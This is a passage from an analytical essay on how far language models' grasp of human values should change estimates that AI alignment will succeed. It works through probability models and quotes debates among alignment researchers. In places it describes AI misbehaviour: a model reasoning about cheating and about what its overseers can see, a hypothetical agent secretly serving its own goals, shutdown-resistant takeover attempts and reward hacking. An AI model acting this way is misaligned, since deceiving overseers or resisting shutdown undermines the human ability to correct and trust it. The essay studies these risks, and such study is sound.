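So far P(caring given identification) has stayed fixed, because it was conditional from the start. In practice, people may estimate the chance of caring without assuming that identification has succeeded, and then keep the same estimate once it has. This is correct only if caring and identification are independent.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that human data does most of the work, meaning that training on human writing and human judgements supplies much of what alignment needs. If it does, identification succeeds with probability 0.9 and caring with probability 0.5. If it doesn't, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.05. Within each case the two are independent. Multiplying out gives the share of all possible worlds in which each thing happens:

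| | Human data does most of the work | It does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Identification succeeds | 27% | 28% | 55% |
| Caring succeeds | 15% | 3.5% | 18.5% |
| Both succeed | 13.5% | 1.4% | 14.9% |

Learning that identification succeeds rules out 45% of the worlds, mostly ones in which human data has little influence. Human data largely shapes the model in 27 of the remaining 55 percentage points, so the probability that it does so rises from 30% to 49%. The chance of caring becomes 0.49 × 0.5 + 0.51 × 0.05, or 27.1%, up from 18.5%. Overall success rises from 14.9% to 27.1%.

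In this example, successful identification is evidence about what kind of world people are in, much as a pupil's good mark in French suggests that their Spanish mark will be good too. It doesn't make caring easier, but it raises the probability of caring by almost half. A pessimist therefore can't dismiss the evidence just by pointing out that knowing and caring are different things, because they are different in this example too.

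The ratio is still 1/P(identification), or 1/0.55, which is about 1.8. Treating the two as independent, with the same totals, would move the estimate from 10.2% to 18.5%, which is also a ratio of 1.8. The shared cause changes where the estimate starts and ends, but not the ratio. It would be a mistake to start at 14.9%, which takes the shared cause into account, and stop at 18.5%, the unconditional estimate of caring, because that would understate the update by more than half.

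The effect depends on identification being a good test of the shared cause. If identification had an 85% chance of succeeding even in worlds where human data does little, seeing it succeed would raise the chance of caring only from 18.5% to 19.0%. So a pessimist who really expected early, usable competence either way can accept that a shared cause may exist and still barely update.

The dependence could also run the other way, if whatever makes a model good at describing human values also makes it worse at acting on them. If we swap the two caring probabilities in the example, seeing identification succeed *lowers* the chance of caring from 36.5% to 27.9%. The chance of overall success still rises, from about 15% to 28%, because we can rule out the 45% of worlds in which identification fails, and all of those would have ended in failure. As long as overall success requires identification,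 learning that identification has succeeded can't lower the chance of overall success. We can't tell from the arithmetic which of these patterns is closer to the truth, because that depends on how models learn.

Failures can also share causes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether the same conditions would defeat several of a sample of alignment techniques at once. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same flaw causes all the failures. The paper describes its analysis as exploratory, but it gives a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of similar techniques as if they were independent.

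### Partial solutions

Setting P(identification) to 1 overstates even Barnett's case. If the evidence instead raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, success becomes 1.6 times as likely, and the person who started at 5% ends up at 8%.

That 0.8 is the probability that the available account of human values is good enough for its purpose, not the share of cases it gets right. An evaluator might agree with thoughtful people on 99% of ordinary questions and still be useless if a powerful system searches for outcomes that the evaluator wrongly rates highly. A much less accurate evaluator might be good enough for a system that people can still correct.

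Soares had a similar disagreement about AI capabilities with Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that understanding protein folding well enough to get 90% of the way to a working nanomachine does not give you 90% of the benefit. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only short distances and then got steadily better. Partial progress in specifying values may add very little until the last pieces are in place, as with nanomachines, or each improvement may help, as with aeroplanes. The aeroplane comparison seems better while people can check a system's output and fix its mistakes, and the nanomachine comparison seems better once they no longer can.

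### Obstacles that join the list later

When one obstacle falls, people may name new ones. This could be a way to avoid updating, but it could also be an honest correction of an incomplete list.

Psychologists have studied this problem using fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported that people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out, and that splitting one branch into two made that part of the problem seem more important. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow found that when a branch is removed, people don't move all of its probability to the "all other" branch. These results suggest that people's early estimates put too little weight on unlisted failures, so P(everything else) was probably too high, and some later additions to the list are justified.

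If a newly noticed obstacle was there all along, it should lower the estimates from both before and after language models. Suppose the person who went from 5% to 10% now notices another requirement, with a 50% chance of being met. Their current estimate falls to 5%, and their earlier one should have been 2.5%. Language models still doubled the chance of success, and the estimate is back at 5% only because the person had been too optimistic before.

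A new obstacle may already be part of an old one. Someone who gave caring a probability of 0.1 might later divide it into instilling the right goal during training and preserving that goal as the system becomes more capable. The two new probabilities must still multiply to 0.1, as 0.4 and 0.25 do. If the person keeps the old 0.1 and multiplies it by 0.25, they count the same difficulty twice. The finding about split branches suggests that people easily make this mistake.

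### The trouble with multiplying many stages

In a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky warned against multiplying a long list of probabilities to reach an estimate, which he called the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy." His example was a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages with a 50% chance each. Trump had passed four of the stages by the time Yudkowsky wrote the post. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the prediction-market estimate was 74%.

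Yudkowsky described three mistakes people make when they estimate an outcome's probability by breaking it into stages. They fail to condition each stage on having passed all the earlier ones, or don't condition strongly enough. They ignore other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to give each stage a moderate probability, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Failing to condition on early successes is the same mistake as ignoring a shared cause, because early successes are evidence about whatever causes the later ones. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 50% chance of passing each. After four successes, the chance that he is strong rises to 54%. His chance of passing both remaining stages is then 55%, rather than the 25% we would get by giving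 each a 50% chance.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is fine if the inputs are right, so Yudkowsky went too far when he advised against this style of reasoning altogether. He had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's many-stage estimate of whether cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that the alternative routes people had suggested seemed much less likely than the main one. A commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

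*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of this kind for AI. It multiplies six conditional probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Soares objected that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about n stages will end up near 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. His own rough estimates were 77% with three stages and 69% with six, and he took the gap as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided the problem.

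Carlsmith answered that some claims really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He argued that if one underlying factor links the stages, it should become its own premise. The example about human data does this, since its first question is whether human data is the main factor. He had also warned in his report that using very few premises can hide how conjunctive a claim is.

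This problem affects the overall estimate more than the size of the update. Splitting "everything else" into ten moderate-looking stages lowers the chance of success before and after the evidence by the same proportion, so the ratio between the two doesn't change. The ratio does change if someone splits *identification* into understanding values, stating them usably and doing both early enough. Giving each a modest 0.8 makes P(identification) 0.51, so achieving it appears to double the chance of alignment. Optimists can therefore commit the multiple-stage fallacy too, by making the obstacle look harder than anyone thought it was.

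### Requirements and safeguards

Soares sees ruin as disjunctive, meaning that any one of many failures would be enough to cause it. Survival is therefore conjunctive, because it requires avoiding all of them. In his reply to Carlsmith, he gave an example with three requirements for reaching 2070 alive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. He assigned them probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, but stressed that these weren't his own numbers.

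A formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows the equivalence. In that model, once an AI has taken over, things go well only if it is both aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. If p₃ is the chance that it isn't aligned, and p₄ is the chance that an aligned AI isn't corrigible, the chance of doom after a takeover is

p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄ = 1 − (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄)

The left side adds up the probabilities of the ways to fail, and the right side subtracts the chance that everything goes well from 1. With p₃ = 0.5 and p₄ = 0.9, both sides equal 95%.

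When success depends on many requirements, removing one may raise the chance of success by only a few percentage points. Ten independent requirements with a probability of 0.8 each give a 10.7% chance of success, and meeting one of them raises it to 13.4%. Soares can therefore accept that language models removed a real obstacle and remain very pessimistic. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each item in a long list of ways to fail can greatly inflate the total probability of failure. If the ten requirements each had a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the chance of success would be 35%, more than three times as high.

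Optimists often use the opposite structure, in which catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways to avoid catastrophe from misaligned AI and gave them chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming that the others had failed. Multiplying the chances of failure gives a 2.6% risk. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objected that calling the probabilities conditional doesn't make them conditional, and that falling back on a general "outside view" at each stage reproduces the fallacy. As a parody, he gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance of extinction.

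The size of the update depends heavily on which structure applies. Suppose someone thinks there is a 95% chance of failure, and good news about language models is worth a factor of two. If the news concerns a requirement for success, the chance of success doubles from 5% to 10%. If it concerns a safeguard that would be enough on its own, the chance of failure halves to 47.5%, and the chance of success rises to 52.5%. Value identification is a requirement in Barnett's argument, since he doesn't claim that it would make an AI safe by itself, so treating it as a safeguard would greatly exaggerate the evidence from language models.

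It may not be a strict requirement either. Carlsmith made this point about Soares's three conditions, arguing that humanity has some chance of surviving even if one of them fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly insists on adding the probability of outcomes that bypass the main chain of events, unless one explicitly assumes that it is zero. Applied to identification, this gives

P(success) = P(identification) × P(success given identification) + P(no identification) × P(success without it)

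Suppose identification has a 50% chance of succeeding, and overall success has a 10% chance with it and a 4% chance without it. Success without it might be possible because developers could build useful systems that follow narrow instructions and never need a full account of human values. The overall chance of success then starts at 7% and rises to 10% when identification succeeds. That is an increase by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 if success required identification. The update shrinks as these alternatives improve, and there is no update if success is just as likely without identification.

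## Whether "it was never central" excuses making no update

Bensinger claims that MIRI never considered a readable value function an important part of the alignment problem. His claim could mean either that people were always likely to solve value identification in time, so solving it is not much of a surprise, or that the caring problem will almost certainly go unsolved, so solving value identification hardly helps.

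### Likely anyway, or hopeless anyway

Either meaning can justify a tiny change in percentage points, but only the first makes the evidence weak. Someone who gave identification a 50% chance and caring only a 1.2% chance should double their estimate of getting both, from 0.6% to 1.2%, when identification succeeds.

The doubling matters if caring later becomes more likely. If a new training method raises the chance of caring to 40%, someone who updated on the good news about identification now puts overall success at 40%. Someone who ignored that news because it moved the total so little still multiplies by 50% and gets 20%.

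MIRI's statements mostly support "hopeless anyway". In the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky compared getting human values into an AI's predictions to having good ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which help but aren't the main problem. He can't have meant literally that success is impossible, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero, and in the same discussion he described one feature of language models as a small update towards success. Bensinger wrote that the main problems lie in reliably aiming a superintelligence at any specific goal. Martin Randall pointed out that Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster has 43 items and that Barnett's argument deals with part of one. He wrote that the rest would be more than enough to kill everyone.

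Soares gave some support to "likely anyway", because he had some hope for identification by a route that doesn't depend on chatbots. He told Barnett that he didn't think value learning was "all that hard, if you're allowed to assume that indirection works". Indirection means telling a machine to find out what careful people would endorse, instead of describing what is good. Soares thought this was probably the right answer in outline, though the details would be difficult to get right. He wanted to point the machine at actual people, and expected that pointing it at a language model's picture of them would turn out much worse, because small flaws in how the model represents human reflection would compound.

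He also gave a rough number, putting the task of picking something worth optimising for at less than 20% of the problem. Barnett's self-described caricature of MIRI's position had put it at 1%. A share of a problem isn't a probability, but if success requires several things, there is a natural way to convert one into the other. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so a requirement that accounts for a share *s* of the total difficulty has a probability of

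P(identification) = P(success)^s

For someone who started with a 5% chance of success, solving identification completely would have these effects:

| Share of the difficulty | Implied P(identification) | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Barnett's caricature; Randall's half an item in 43 is about the same) | 0.97 | 5.2% |
| 20% (Soares's upper limit) | 0.55 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.22 | 22.4% |

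Solving "less than a fifth of the problem" would, at the upper limit, nearly double the chance of success from 5%. Soares would not grant that language models have solved all of that part. He said the hard part of specifying values was finding concepts that remain good targets under very strong optimisation, and that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does not achieve this. If the models have solved only a quarter of his 20%, the chance of success rises from 5% to 5.8%.

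Bensinger suggested another reason identification might not matter, which is that people may not need it. He would be satisfied with an AI that built the equipment for scanning and emulating human brains and then shut itself down. Such an AI might not need to think about anything outside one room, let alone settle questions of ethics. Elsewhere in the discussion, Barnett argued that even an AI built for limited tasks has to learn from its training data which outcomes people value, and that MIRI's writers still described this as difficult around 2015. An AI with a narrow task does need to understand less of human values, but it would still have to recognise which side effects people would object to, and chatbots are fairly good at that.

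### If failure would have been bad news

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Barnett had misunderstood what was going on, but conceded that GPT-4's common sense "logically has to be more than zero evidence" that alignment is easier than people thought. He based this on how people would have reacted if GPT-4 had lacked common sense or been unable to give answers that pleased anyone.

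This argument relies on a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Before an observation, your estimate must equal the average of the estimates you would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(hard) = P(competence) × P(hard given competence) + P(no competence) × P(hard given no competence)

If one result would raise your estimate, the other must lower it. Otherwise the average couldn't equal the estimate you started with.

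Suppose a pessimist was 90% sure that alignment is hard, gave value competence a 90% chance of arriving as early as it did, and would have raised their estimate to 97% if it hadn't. Then 0.90 = 0.90 × P(hard given competence) + 0.10 × 0.97, so P(hard given competence) is 0.803/0.90, or 89.2%. The 10% chance of a seven-point rise has to be balanced by a 90% chance of a smaller fall, so the arrival of value competence should lower the pessimist's estimate by about 0.8 points.

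The size of the fall depends heavily on how confidently the person expected competence. Here are the results for other people who also started at 90%:

| Chance they gave early competence | Estimate now, if absence would have meant 97% | Lowest possible estimate now |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| 30% | 73.7% | 66.7% |

The last column shows the case in which the absence of competence would have made them certain that alignment is hard. Someone who really gave competence a 90% chance should therefore lower their estimate by at most 1.1 points, whatever they think about the connection between competence and alignment. Someone who gave it 30% might need to lower theirs much more. The 97% is probably too high for that person, though, since people are rarely alarmed when something they didn't expect fails to happen. If absence would have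 raised their estimate only to 92%, it should now be 85.3%.

A surprising observation doesn't necessarily require an update about alignment. One commenter argued that GPT-4 showed that systems well below human level can speak fluently, recall facts and reason a little, and that ordinary moral judgement follows from those abilities. MIRI had always placed the hard problems at human level and above, so GPT-4 could surprise its researchers without giving them much evidence about those problems. This position is consistent, because if early competence was equally unlikely whether alignment is hard or easy, the likelihood ratio is 1. But anyone who holds this view must also accept that chatbots with no grasp of ethics would have left their estimate unchanged.

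It is hard for MIRI's researchers to say that machines' ability to understand what people mean was never central to their case, because some of their older arguments used the lack of that ability as a reason for pessimism. In 2013 Bensinger rejected the shortcut of telling a machine to be friendly, partly because nobody had solved language understanding. If that unsolved problem was part of the case that alignment is difficult, then language models' ability to understand language must weaken the case.

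A year after his original post, Barnett applied similar reasoning to the models' conduct in the restatement that accompanies *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that people around 2015 commonly imagined an AI that would pursue its assigned goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually carry out requests as users intend. Bensinger has explained that the story of the enchanted broom filling a cauldron was not a forecast about household chores. Still, if the first capable chatbots had behaved like the broom, pessimists would surely have cited them as confirmation, so the fact that they mostly don't must be some evidence against the pessimists' view.

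Mowshowitz thought GPT-4's answers counted for little because developers trained it on human feedback. It therefore gives answers that people are likely to approve of, whether or not it would act well elsewhere. Given that training, pleasing answers are likely on either view, so they are weak evidence about the caring problem. But this argument assumes that the training works, which nobody knew in 2010. For someone judging by what people knew then, the success of the training is part of the evidence.

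He added that the update holds only if we ignore the danger of being led to the wrong approach. Polite chatbots might lead developers to rely on a method that fails later. That would lower the chance of getting everything else right, even though identification had become easier.

### Deep learning as bad news

Yudkowsky agreed that having language models at the centre of AI would count slightly in favour of alignment success. But he wrote that AI arriving through deep learning at all was a "huge update against alignment success", because deep learning is so opaque.

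A pessimist who makes both of these updates can still end up gloomier than before. Suppose someone in 2008 gave success a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9. If the opacity of neural networks divides the odds by four, they fall to 1:36, or 2.7%. If language models multiply the odds by 1.5, they rise to 1:24, or 4%. This person is much more pessimistic than in 2008, but less so than they would be without language models.

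However, neural networks were already opaque when they learned to play Go, years before chatbots became fluent. Someone who had already become more pessimistic about alignment because of this bad news can't count it again to offset the good news from GPT-4.

A commenter called Noosphere89 disputed the bad news itself, arguing that developers can read and change every number inside a network, and that this is partly why AI works so well. Another commenter replied that access to the numbers is not the same as understanding how they produce an answer. The reply seems right about checking a model's aims, but the access does give developers a lot of control during training. Whether deep learning is good or bad news overall depends on what someone expected instead; it is clearly worse than a program whose designers understood every part.

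Yudkowsky made the small favourable update because he thought people might find a way to make sentences in human language an essential part of how an AI thinks. He saw little hope in a model's ability to predict answers to questions about values because, in his view, no sane plan would put its picture of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would prefer to instil goals such as corrigibility or having a low impact on the world, which he said are not in the training data because people don't have such values. A commenter objected that people do write about these ideas, and that corrigibility is an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". This is a good objection about concepts, since a model can learn from text about a motive that nobody has, but it doesn't show that training can instil the motive.

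### What the competence is for

Bensinger thought a major update required a specific way to use the models to solve part of the alignment problem. A commenter had summarised Barnett's position, with Barnett's approval, as saying that a very short program could now point to roughly human values by asking a language model what is good. Bensinger replied that a program could be just as short if it dialled a random phone number and asked whoever answered what is good. Nobody thinks this solves part of alignment, and he didn't think ringing a moral philosopher would either.

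The comparison leaves out some differences. A person on the phone lacks context, can't follow all of the machine's reasoning and would take far too long to consult about every decision. Another commenter pointed out that a model could train a new system much faster and for much longer than a person could. But phoning a person also fails because the person is less intelligent than the superintelligence asking for advice, and a chatbot has the same weakness unless it improves along with the system it judges.

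The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked Barnett whether he was proposing to have a model rate outcomes as good or bad, use the ratings to train a more agentic system, and assume a solution to "inner alignment", the problem of getting the trained system to adopt the intended goal. Barnett said yes, with some caveats about the details, and gave this general strategy a better than 50% chance of working to his own satisfaction. Kokotajlo replied that solving inner alignment sounded like basically the whole alignment problem. Because Barnett's figure assumes that inner alignment is solved, it can't serve as an estimate of overall success.

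Developers were already using models as judges before this exchange, as in Constitutional AI. That meets Bensinger's demand for a specific use, but not his demand for one known to work on systems more capable than people.

His condition is also too strict as a general rule about evidence. A doctor can learn from a blood test that a patient is likely to recover, even if the result doesn't change the treatment. Similarly, early value competence might show that training on human text shapes more of a model than people expected, which would be encouraging even if nobody used the model as a judge. The condition makes more sense for the narrower claim that the competence is a tool for alignment.

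The commenter Gallabytes proposed another use, forcing a system to think in text that a person can read. Because language can express so much, Gallabytes expected such systems to compete well with other designs and often beat them. Bensinger asked whether this was supposed to solve a major part of the problem, alone or with a few similar ideas. MIRI had explored the approach in its Visible Thoughts Project, but he distinguished starting a research direction that had some chance of being useful from making a breakthrough on the problem.

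Yudkowsky said that models' readable reasoning had led him to make a small update, so the two sides agreed about the update's direction and disagreed about its size. The reasoning isn't always readable, though. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, read out a model's reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. The model made some fairly clear remarks about what its overseers might see, but between them it kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions". A reader could tell that the model was considering deception, which is useful, but much of the rest was gibberish.

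### An update that may have come earlier

Soares had a different reason for not reacting to GPT-4. He recalled a conversation from late 2021 or early 2022 in which people from OpenAI, or possibly Anthropic, suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions. He predicted that the models would find these no harder than other questions. He therefore wasn't surprised when GPT-4 answered them well, and didn't count it as much evidence.

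Randall thought this made sense, but pointed out that Barnett was describing a change between 2007 and 2023. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so Soares could have finished updating by the time of the conversation. In the review accompanying *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Randall wrote that many people had updated when GPT-3 came out, and he imagined that MIRI and other experts had worked it out even earlier.

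Soares's prediction also covers only part of what happened. He expected models that were good with language to be good at answering ethical questions too, but that doesn't show he expected models to be so good with language long before they were dangerous. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect this.

Suppose someone in 2010 gave alignment a 3% chance of success, early fluency a 30% chance, and fluent models a 95% chance of handling ethics well. If success requires both early fluency and good handling of ethics, seeing GPT-3's fluency should raise their estimate of success to 10% (3% / 0.3). Seeing GPT-4 handle ethics well should then raise it only to 10.5% (10% / 0.95). They would be right that GPT-4 barely changed their estimate, but language models as a whole more than tripled it.

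### Counting failures but not successes

In the same talk, Carlsmith complained that some people update strongly on alignment failures but refuse to learn anything from the ways alignment has been easy so far. His example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose bizarre behaviour in early 2023 alarmed many people. He argued that if Sydney was evidence that alignment is hard, then chatbots that don't behave like Sydney are evidence that it is easier.

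A chatbot's bad behavior can be stronger evidence about alignment difficulty than good behavior. Suppose a newly released chatbot has a 30% chance of behaving like Sydney if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. One failure then triples the odds that alignment is hard, while one well-behaved chatbot multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. It takes between four and five well-behaved chatbots to cancel one failure, and more if they were all trained similarly. A pessimist can therefore react much more to Sydney than to the next polite chatbot, but can't ignore polite chatbots indefinitely.

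Despite the successes, Carlsmith found it plausible that AIs built with current methods would end up with alien motives, partly because machine learning keeps producing strange behaviour.

Optimists can make the opposite mistake if they treat the absence of clumsy takeover attempts as a sign of good motives, then dismiss any that appear as bugs. In 2023 a commenter called dsj argued that GPT-4 was clever enough to understand the consequences of being shut down but not clever enough to hide a strong wish to prevent it, so if it had such a wish, people would already have seen incompetent takeover attempts. That inference is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it must become more worried if such attempts do appear.

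Barnett came close to treating failures only as signs that a model is unfinished when he wrote that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people's grasp of what is worth pursuing, and that he expected later models to fix almost all the remaining bugs. If that is all failures show, successes can't show much about alignment either. To his credit, he offered to bet on the prediction, which made it testable. One sceptic in the discussion expected progress to resemble that of self-driving cars, where getting something mostly right is far easier than making it reliably avoid mistakes.

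Vojta Kovarik, who largely shared MIRI's view, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences but thought the real problem was getting powerful AIs to care robustly. He said he would update if developers could, without relying on extra filters, make models that users can't talk into breaking their rules. Stating this in advance makes the result much harder to explain away later.

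### When an estimate can stay where it is

A pessimist may not need to update much if they wrote down a confident prediction that AI would have a usable grasp of human values long before it became dangerous. Predicting that AIs would *eventually* understand people is not enough, because it leaves out the timing. Soares's recollection of a prediction is relevant, but the prediction came after GPT-3 and he was relying on memory. Even someone who had written down a 90% forecast would need to update slightly, as the earlier calculation shows.

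Someone may also have updated already. In that case, they should be able to say roughly when their estimate of alignment difficulty fell and by how much. Someone who halved their odds of failure when GPT-3 came out can say they already expected GPT-4's abilities, but someone who never lowered their estimate can't use that explanation.

An estimate can also stay the same because two updates cancel out. Someone who put the chance of failure at 95% in both 2010 and 2023 may think that language models halved the odds of failure and that the opacity of deep learning doubled them again. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it has still updated on the good news from language models. If researchers later learn to read what is going on inside networks, this person should expect to become more optimistic.

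## Whether a machine that knows human values is easier to make care

Once people have a usable account of human values, the chance of success is the chance that an AI will act on it, assuming everything else goes right. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% may agree completely about what language models have achieved so far. They disagree about whether it is easier to make a machine care about human values if it already knows them.

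### A short pointer to something complicated

Barnett's case for thinking that it is easier has four premises:

1. Human values are complicated, so a full description of them is long.
2. The longer the description of a goal, the harder it is to get that goal into an AI.
3. Language models supply, or soon will, a readable function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.
4. A goal can refer to that function without repeating its contents, and the reference is short.

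Developers then only have to instil the reference, which should be easier than instilling all of human value. This is the pointer argument. In programming, a pointer is the address of some data and takes up very little memory however large the data is.

MIRI's own writers supplied the second premise. An Arbital page said that building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right thing were very simple to encode. It described the complexity of value as the further claim that niceness takes a lot of work to specify. Barnett reasonably asked why Yudkowsky would bring up complexity if it had no bearing on how hard it is to make an AI care.

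Yudkowsky replied that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches to alignment, but that those approaches would still be infeasible because no one knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal, even a short one.

Some invented numbers show when each of them would be right. Suppose a full description of human values takes 1,000 bits and a pointer to a good evaluator takes 25. Suppose also that training lets developers fix a certain number of bits of an AI's goal and leaves the rest to chance. Each bit left to chance halves the probability of getting the intended goal:

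| Bits that developers control | Chance of instilling the pointer | Chance of instilling the full description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 34 million | Practically none |
| 30 | Certain | Practically none |
| 2,000 | Certain | Certain |

The pointer makes a practical difference only in the middle row. With no control, both goals are out of reach. A commenter used this to criticise one version of the pessimists' argument, reasoning that if an AI's goals are drawn at random, they will almost certainly miss any particular target, so the complexity of human values adds very little to the case. The commenter also thought that machines now compute very complicated functions without trouble, and that the main difficulty, if there is one, is getting such a function to serve as the AI's values.

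The pointer argument works if developers have some control over an AI's goals, but not enough to spell out everything they want. Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much control training gives developers, and the argument doesn't settle that.

### A judge on the telephone

Bensinger challenges the pointer argument with a comparison to dialling a random phone number. The comparison shows that a program can be short and reach someone with decent values without solving alignment. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks shortness is enough, but it doesn't settle whether a better judge would help.

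A commenter defended the better judge by pointing out that a language model understands human values while developers are still shaping it, unlike the AI in MIRI's older picture, so developers can refer to that understanding when they set the model's goals. The commenter compared consulting such a model to calling someone as smart as you who is plugged into your brain and follows your train of thought. The commenter admitted that consulting a model this way is hard to do properly with current tools for reading and steering models.

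Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky has said that plans to increase human intelligence have a real chance of turning out well. This suggests a judge with decent values could work if it stayed as intelligent as the machine.

However, a judge built from the same network as the system it judges may share that system's faults. If training has taught the network to mistake flattery for help, it may make that mistake both when acting and when judging. A stranger acting as judge is slow and badly informed but independent. Developers can recover some independence by using an older or smaller model as the judge, but that judge is again less capable than the system.

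### Goals written in plain English

Developers who train a model on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, already rely on the model's own concepts. The reasoning is that examples never settle where a category ends, whereas a sentence covers cases that nobody listed, if the model understands the language. If training ties the model's conduct to the sentence, less depends on how the model generalises. One optimist wrote that value no longer looks so fragile when people specify it through a network's learned concepts instead of a program that breaks if a single character is wrong.

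Two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, give the most detailed argument of this kind in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They use "language agent" to mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as English sentences. They describe an experiment in which such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a written backstory and a growing record of its observations, and the language model picked out the important memories and wrote a plan for the day. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day canvassing his neighbours.

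They contrast these agents with older ones that learn from numerical rewards. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. Another team trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it tended to pick the gem, because nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered. People can tell a language agent whether they mean the colour or the shape.

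Their argument runs as follows:

1. Much of the risk from misaligned AI comes from rewarding the wrong thing, or from a system learning the wrong goal from a correct reward.
2. An agent with a goal in English largely avoids both problems, because its language model knows what the sentence means.
3. People can read the agent's stored plans, so they can catch and disable a dangerous agent.
4. Future AI with general abilities could well have this design.

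They conclude that language agents should lower the estimated risk by about a factor of ten. To illustrate, they take the last four probabilities in Carlsmith's estimate (40%, 65%, 40% and 95%), which multiply to a risk of about 10% if AI with general abilities arrives. They then divide the first and third of these by ten and halve the second:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%

With milder cuts of 50%, 25% and 50%, they get 1.9%. The risk falls by a factor of about 5 in this calculation and 200 in the other. The difference comes entirely from how they translate "very substantial" and "moderate" into numbers, so neither figure measures the strength of the evidence. The cuts also include a guess about how widely developers will use this design.

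The language model inside the agent might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future "GPT-10" that is supposed to plan a Valentine's Day party but writes a plan that secretly serves its own goals. They reply that the model has not been told that its answers drive an agent and knows nothing about how the agent works. Its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could carry out a long scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

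This was a fair description of agents in 2023. Since then, developers have trained models to work as agents, often with the reinforcement learning that the philosophers had hoped language agents would replace, so a model's ignorance of its role no longer offers much protection. The readable memory still helps if the sentences mean what they appear to mean. When readers questioned this, the philosophers replied that the sentences need not have exactly their English meanings, as long as people can work out a translation from the agent's design. They agreed that their safety claims needed empirical testing.

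They also discuss an agent that is running a mining submersible, cut off from its operators, when it comes across an unknown intelligent life form that the mining harms. They accept that the agent might dangerously carry on mining, but think a human might too. A model with a good grasp of human values could probably say that the mining should stop. Its instruction to extract minerals doesn't include stopping in such a case, so whether it stops depends on how far those values govern its actions.

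### Predicting what people want

Yudkowsky argues against a large update by distinguishing what an AI predicts from what it prefers. He thinks it is straightforward in theory to make a machine predict accurately, but hard in theory to shape its preferences. On this view, a language model's moral answers are predictions of what people would say, so better answers are progress on the straightforward part and give little reason for hope about the hard part. He agrees that an AI must represent human values before it can pursue them, but compares that representation to the ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be a real part of the machine but not the hard part to build.

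In making this comparison, he assumes much of what he needs to show. Better bearings don't bring perpetual motion any closer, because physics rules it out, and nobody has shown that anything similar rules out a machine that cares. If a machine were merely very hard to build, better parts would modestly improve the chances of building it.

Alex Turner attacked the claim that the answers are only predictions. He asked what anyone knows about the inside of a language model that counts as evidence for this. The best argument he could think of for it is that pretraining minimises a measure of prediction error, which information theory connects to probability, and a set of axioms connects probability to rational belief. But this describes what the training rewards, and doesn't show that the resulting network has beliefs and no wants. Turner didn't claim that models have humanlike motives, though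 he thought it quite possible. He argued that when developers change a model's behaviour, for example by making it flatter users less, their success is real evidence that they have some control over its motives.

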